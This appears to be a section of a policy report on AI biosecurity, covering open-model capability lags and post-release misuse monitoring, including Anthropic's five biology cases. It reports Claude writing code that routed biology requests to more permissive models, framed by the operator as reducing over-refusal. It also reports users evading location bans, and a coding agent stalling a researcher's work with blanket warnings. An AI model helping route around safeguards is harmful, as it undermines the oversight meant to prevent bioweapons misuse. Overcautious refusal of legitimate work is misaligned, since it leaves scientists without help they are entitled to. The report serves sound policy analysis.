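The estimates differ mainly because they come from different tests. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4%, and Claude Mythos Preview, a much stronger model, scored 92.9%. On a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Mythos Preview scored 80.1%. GPQA is nearly saturated, so it can't show much of a gap. Long tasks on unpublished material separate the models better. Both kinds of ability matter for misuse, and open models seem closer to the frontier in answering questions than in carrying out long projects.

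None of the lags in the table is for biology alone. AISI says its cybersecurity results don't support conclusions about other abilities. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also covers only cybersecurity. In its tests, Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did better than GLM-5.2 but much worse than the best American models. SecureBio publishes a dashboard of biology scores for models from nine companies, but these are tests of the model alone. Nobody appears to have run a biology uplift trial with a leading open model of 2026.

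CAISI tested how GLM-5.2 responds to sensitive biology questions. The model answered them more often and in more detail than the American models in the comparison, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI measured only whether the model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, so some of the answers may have been wrong. The result is most relevant to casual users, because a determined user could remove the refusals from any downloaded model.

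Indirect evidence also suggests that open models have reached a level OpenAI would treat as dangerous. OpenAI has treated its main models as High in biology since GPT-5, and by CAISI's overall score, the open model GLM-5.2 is about as capable as GPT-5.2, a later model in that series. That score doesn't include laboratory troubleshooting, and OpenAI classified GPT-5 as High as a precaution, so the comparison may not hold for biological weapons. If it does, open models have already exceeded the capability limit OpenAI set for gpt-oss.

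Whether the leading Chinese models will remain open is uncertain. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source, but also for AI to be secure and controllable. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government wants both and has not yet decided how to balance them. Restrictions in China would probably lengthen the lag, because developers elsewhere have published fewer models of this strength.

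Righetti's estimates give a rough idea of what a few months are worth. In his main scenario, a capable model raises the annual chance of a deliberate epidemic by 0.9 percentage points. Suppose that a company publishes such a model six months before a rival would have published an equally good one, and that safeguards on hosted models would have prevented the increase until then. The early release adds about 0.45 percentage points to the chance of an epidemic. With an average of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, that is

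$$0.0045 \times 2{,}500{,}000 \approx 11{,}000$$

expected deaths. If no rival would have published for ten years, the same decision would add about 9 percentage points and 225,000 expected deaths. The inputs are very uncertain, but the twentyfold difference comes entirely from what other developers would have done. A company that argues that its release changes little is therefore making a forecast about its competitors, and it should publish the evidence for that forecast along with its test results.

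## Watching for misuse after release

The developer of a hosted model can look for people trying to misuse it. Tests before release can't show whether anyone is attempting an attack, because they only measure what a model could do for an attacker. AI companies had published very little evidence about such attempts in biology until September 2026, when Anthropic described five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that might have supported biological weapons. The company could not determine whether any of the research was meant to cause harm.

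### From a flagged conversation to a ban

Monitoring starts with software, because no staff could read millions of conversations. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which is mainly about threats of violence, describes the usual steps. Software flags suspicious conversations using classifiers, lists of blocked material and models that reason about the text. Trained reviewers then read each one alongside the surrounding messages and the user's earlier behaviour. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for a deeper investigation. After a ban, OpenAI may close the user's other accounts and try to prevent new ones. The company uses the same combination of software and reviewers for biology, according to its *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*.

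Reviewers need the wider context because one message rarely shows whether someone is misusing a model. Ten questions might each look normal from a student writing an essay but together describe a plan for an attack. One reason Anthropic gives for keeping records of how customers use its strongest models is that some attacks become visible only across multiple requests.

Many businesses object to such records because their requests contain confidential information. They prefer zero data retention, which means the developer doesn't store their conversations. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reported on 2 September 2026 that Anthropic was giving in to these customers' objections. The company planned a new system that would eventually offer the same privacy while still detecting misuse. Eight days later, its threat report listed data retention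 among the requirements for safe access in biology. The two positions are compatible if the new system can recognise a pattern across many requests without Anthropic storing them. If it can't, Anthropic will have the most difficulty investigating the customers with the most privacy.

Investigators can also check where a user connects from, whether the account is linked to others that the company has banned, and which institution the user's documents mention. These signals matter most in biology, because so much of it is dual-use.

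The last step is deciding whether to tell the authorities. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to others. That test suits a threatened shooting better than a research project, which may be years from producing anything. Even for shootings, the decision is difficult. In *OpenAI Flagged a Mass Shooter's Troubling Conversations With ChatGPT Before the Incident*, Christian describes how employees urged the company to warn the police about a user who later carried out a mass shooting in Canada, but its leaders decided not to.

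OpenAI made similar decisions about users who asked about biological weapons and poisons. *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation based partly on interviews with current and former employees of AI companies. Hundreds of users had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons, most of them about poisons. Experts who later reviewed the exchanges judged some of the answers accurate. OpenAI banned the users but did not tell the authorities, and The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* notes that no law required it to.

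A company sees only the conversation, while the police may know that the same person has made threats or bought suspicious materials. A company that waits until a conversation alone proves the danger will miss cases that the police could have recognised by combining the conversation with what they already knew. But if it reported everyone who asks about poison, many of the reports would be about people with innocent reasons to ask, such as novelists and curious teenagers.

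### The five cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In all five biological cases, users got around the rules that bar some countries from using Claude. Anthropic withholds the names of the scientists, institutions and countries and does not assert that anyone intended harm. None of the cases involved Fable or Mythos models.

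| Work | Claude models | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|---|
| Grant application to make a mosquito-borne virus more dangerous | Not disclosed | Blocked the application, but Claude later edited related documents |
| Experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals | Sonnet 4, Haiku 4.5 | Kept the work on weaker models, which helped for weeks |
| Grant application on how viruses related to smallpox evade immune defences | Opus 5 | Did not block it |
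| Collection of venom molecules and a program to optimise them | Not disclosed | Largely let it proceed |
| Redesign of toxins by computer | Not disclosed | Largely let it proceed |

The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about planning experiments, analysing data and writing up results. Labels in the data suggested that the research group had the viruses in its laboratory. Anthropic judged that Claude's help was mostly clerical, and credits its classifiers with keeping the work off stronger models. This was only a partial success, because the researcher still got weeks of help from older models with weaker safeguards. When Anthropic retired Sonnet 4, the researcher moved to Haiku 4.5.

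Opus 5 gave much more substantial help with the second grant application. In about an hour, it drafted the whole document, including the central hypothesis and the design of the experiments. The user was one of more than a dozen unrelated customers sharing a reseller's account. The classifiers allowed the work because the application proposed to weaken a virus, although understanding how to weaken a virus can also help someone who wants to strengthen one.

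The venom project was meant to find painkillers and antidepressants, but some of the molecules in its collection could cause paralysis. The toxin researcher also described mostly medical aims, but told Claude to describe the research subject vaguely in progress reports to a national research programme. Anthropic had designed its classifier to keep novices from making known weapons capable of catastrophe, so the classifier did not stop specialists working on new molecules. Anthropic banned the accounts for breaking its location rules and did not have to decide whether the research was dangerous, so the bans are not evidence that it was.

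Press coverage made the safeguards sound more effective than they were. *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (Volz) and *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* (McPhillips) have headlines that suggest Claude refused to help. Claude did refuse to help with the first grant application, but in the other four cases it did much of what the users asked before Anthropic banned them.

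### One grant application, two readings

In May 2026, Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for gain-of-function research, which alters an organism to give it a new or stronger property. The scientists wanted to find changes that would help a mosquito-borne virus spread and escape immune defences, and to test which versions caused the worst disease in animals. The two teams that altered H5N1 in 2011 did the same general kind of research, which leading journals published.

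The application was ordinary scientific writing. Its danger depended on who was asking and why, and it would probably have read much the same whether the scientists wanted a vaccine or a weapon.

Several facts supported the more worrying reading. Civilian researchers had apparently planned the project, but the work was to take place at a military research institute. The request came through a platform that concealed its users' location and served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists with links to civilian or military institutions. Later documents described the changes to the virus as losses of function rather than gains, possibly to make the work look safer. Anthropic also took these documents as a sign that the research had gone beyond a proposal.

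The innocent explanation also has good support. The virus already makes many people ill and has no licensed treatment, so scientists have an obvious reason to study it. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, that all the pathogens in the report are current public health threats. He added that a military institute is not necessarily part of a weapons programme, since the US military also studies diseases that could affect its troops. Another expert thought the cases could involve legitimate researchers who wanted the same help that American and European colleagues already had.

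Concealment is weaker evidence of misuse than it seems. A scientist in a blocked country can't use Claude without hiding his location, so honest and dishonest users there would both hide it. In this case, the platform's developer arranged the concealment for every customer, and an individual virologist might not have known the details.

The general rule for weighing such evidence is to multiply the odds that a project is part of a weapons programme by a ratio:

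$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{weapons work})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{legitimate work})}$$

Since everyone in a blocked country has to conceal their location, that ratio is about 1 and the odds barely change. The involvement of a military institute is more informative. If 80% of weapons projects involve one, compared with 10% of legitimate projects on similar viruses, the odds rise eightfold. If one such project in 1,000 is weapons work, the chance that a project is weapons work rises from 0.1% to about 0.8% when a military institute is involved. If one in 20 is, the chance rises from 5% to about 30%.

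These figures are invented, but they show why the same application could reasonably alarm one reader and not another. The starting odds depend mostly on whether the country has an active weapons programme, which a government may know and an AI company usually doesn't. Koblentz would also look at the researcher's publications, the institution's affiliations and the source of the funding before deciding.

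Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Volz, "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised," but he found the military connection concerning. Andrew Weber, a former US defence official who reviewed the report before its release, went further and described the findings as examples of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. The published evidence doesn't establish that. A public accusation needs much stronger proof than a refusal to help, which a small chance of a catastrophe may justify.

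The bans had little lasting effect. Anthropic closed the accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks behind them, and shared its findings with affected AI companies and governments. The platform's operator was back within days, and also changed the platform to send biology requests to other companies' more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this change after the operator presented it as a way to reduce over-refusal.

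### What a handful of cases can show

Anthropic takes the cases as evidence that scientists linked to "state actors of concern" do significant dual-use research and routinely evade its controls to use Claude for it. It says they are not evidence "of the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude". If the company has described the cases accurately, they are good evidence for the narrower claim that specialists in blocked countries want the model and can get it. But they show little about weapons, because nobody outside the projects knows what the results were for.

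Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity connected with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts. McPhillips reported all of them as potentially concerning, but Anthropic described most as ordinary civilian science. It said only some had notable dual-use potential and didn't give a number.

A small number of detected cases could mean that misuse is rare or that the monitoring is poor. A company that finds five cases probably had about ten in total if it catches half of all misuse, and about 500 if it catches 1%. Anthropic's five cases also aren't a full count, because it chose them as examples.

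Openly malicious use by capable people may be uncommon. Anthropic says it selected its most notable cases, and even these were ambiguous. But the company warns that sophisticated users hide their intentions, so the people it catches most easily may be the least dangerous. Refusals can also make detection harder. Once the platform began sending biology requests to other models, Anthropic could no longer see the requests it most wanted to know about.

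A developer could estimate how much it misses. One way is to have testers imitate misuse from ordinary-looking accounts and count how many the monitoring team finds, without warning the team in advance. Another comes from ecology, where researchers estimate an animal population by catching animals twice and counting how many turn up both times. Suppose that classifiers find 20 suspicious projects, a separate search of account records finds 15, and six appear in both lists. The account search has caught six of the classifiers' 20, or 30%. If it catches the same share of all projects, the total is

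$$\frac{20 \times 15}{6} = 50$$

The two searches together found 29 projects, so about 21 would remain undetected. This estimate assumes the searches are independent. If some users are good at hiding from both, as a careful weapons programme would be, the true number of undetected projects is higher.

### Who checks the company

Anthropic decided which requests to block, which accounts to investigate and which cases to publish. The National (2026) quoted an X user who complained that the company's claims "cannot be verified" and that the media repeated them without question. Common Dreams reported that Greg Casar, a member of Congress, objected to the country relying on companies to block weapons of mass destruction voluntarily. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, credited Anthropic for finding and publishing the cases but regretted that no US policy requires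 developers to assess such risks.

The report's conclusion that vetted access is the only safe way to offer advanced biological abilities serves Anthropic's interests, because Anthropic already sells its strongest models that way. But the report also includes embarrassing details, such as Claude helping to draft one grant application and to write the code that sent requests elsewhere. A company that wanted only to advertise its safeguards would probably have left these out, so the published cases are more believable, though they may not be representative.

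Weber and Susan Monarez, a former director of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, reviewed the report before publication. A more useful review would cover the underlying conversations and a random sample of flagged cases that Anthropic had dismissed. Reviewers who see only the cases a company considers serious can find false alarms but not the cases it wrongly dismissed. Government reviewers could also compare the conversations with intelligence about the institutions involved. Bettelheim and Owens suggest that CAISI could become a focal point for government oversight of new models, and it might be well suited to conduct these reviews too.

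### Incident reports, appeals and rules for access

Incident reports would be easier to compare if every company recorded the same facts: in general terms, what the user wanted, which model responded, whether it helped, how the company found the case, and how confident the company was about the user's intent. Each company would also need to report how many conversations it had searched, because five cases in a thousand conversations would suggest a much higher rate of misuse than five in a billion.

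Sharing details of suspected misuse matters because one project can use several companies' models. Gounder points out that Anthropic did not name the model that received the requests Claude refused, or say whether it answered. Anthropic may not know, and only the other developer's records could show whether the refusal stopped the work or moved it to the other model. Companies could share the details privately with each other and a government body, and publish totals that don't identify scientists who may be innocent.

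Public databases can't yet fill this gap, because they depend on what companies disclose or employees leak. OECD's *AI Chatbots Provide Detailed Instructions for Biological Weapons, Exposing Safety Failures* (2026), an entry in an incident monitor run by an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, covers the ChatGPT conversations. Its machine-written summary describes detailed and accurate instructions for biological weapons and poisons, but omits that most of the requests were about poisons and that the experts had judged only some of the answers accurate. California's reporting rule probably doesn't fill the gap either, since a suspicious grant application that has harmed nobody is unlikely to count as a serious safety incident.

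Scientists also need a way to challenge mistakes. Anthropic (2025) reported 690,000 banned accounts and 35,000 appeals in the first half of 2025. For the second half, the campaign group No AI Lockout cites company figures of 1.45 million bans, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 successful appeals. These totals cover every kind of violation, and nobody has published separate figures for biology.

About 3.3% of appeals succeeded, but fewer than 4% of banned users appealed, so the share of all bans that were wrong is unknown. It was about 0.1% if nobody else had a good case. If wrongful bans were as common among users who didn't appeal, there were about 47,000. A company could estimate the error rate by having fresh reviewers examine a random sample of all bans, appealed or not.

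A scientist whose request is blocked needs a reviewer who understands the work and an explanation specific enough to respond to. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, a researcher with a deadline describes leaving the company's coding agent to work overnight. The agent stopped and displayed a general warning about biological research, with an invitation to apply for trusted access. The researcher asked for whatever part of the answer was allowed and got the same warning. A developer has good reason not to reveal exactly what triggers its classifiers, but it could still offer a quick review by a biologist.

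Finally, developers could decide in advance what evidence would make them tighten or relax access. When Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology restrictions, outsiders couldn't tell what result would have kept them in place. A published rule might require tighter limits if testers' simulated attacks got past the monitoring too often, or if investigators confirmed that a vetted customer had misused the model. It might allow looser limits if reviewers found that nearly all the blocked requests in some field were legitimate and that freely available models already gave the same help. The rule should cover older models too, since the bird flu researcher got weeks of help from models that Anthropic no longer considered its best.
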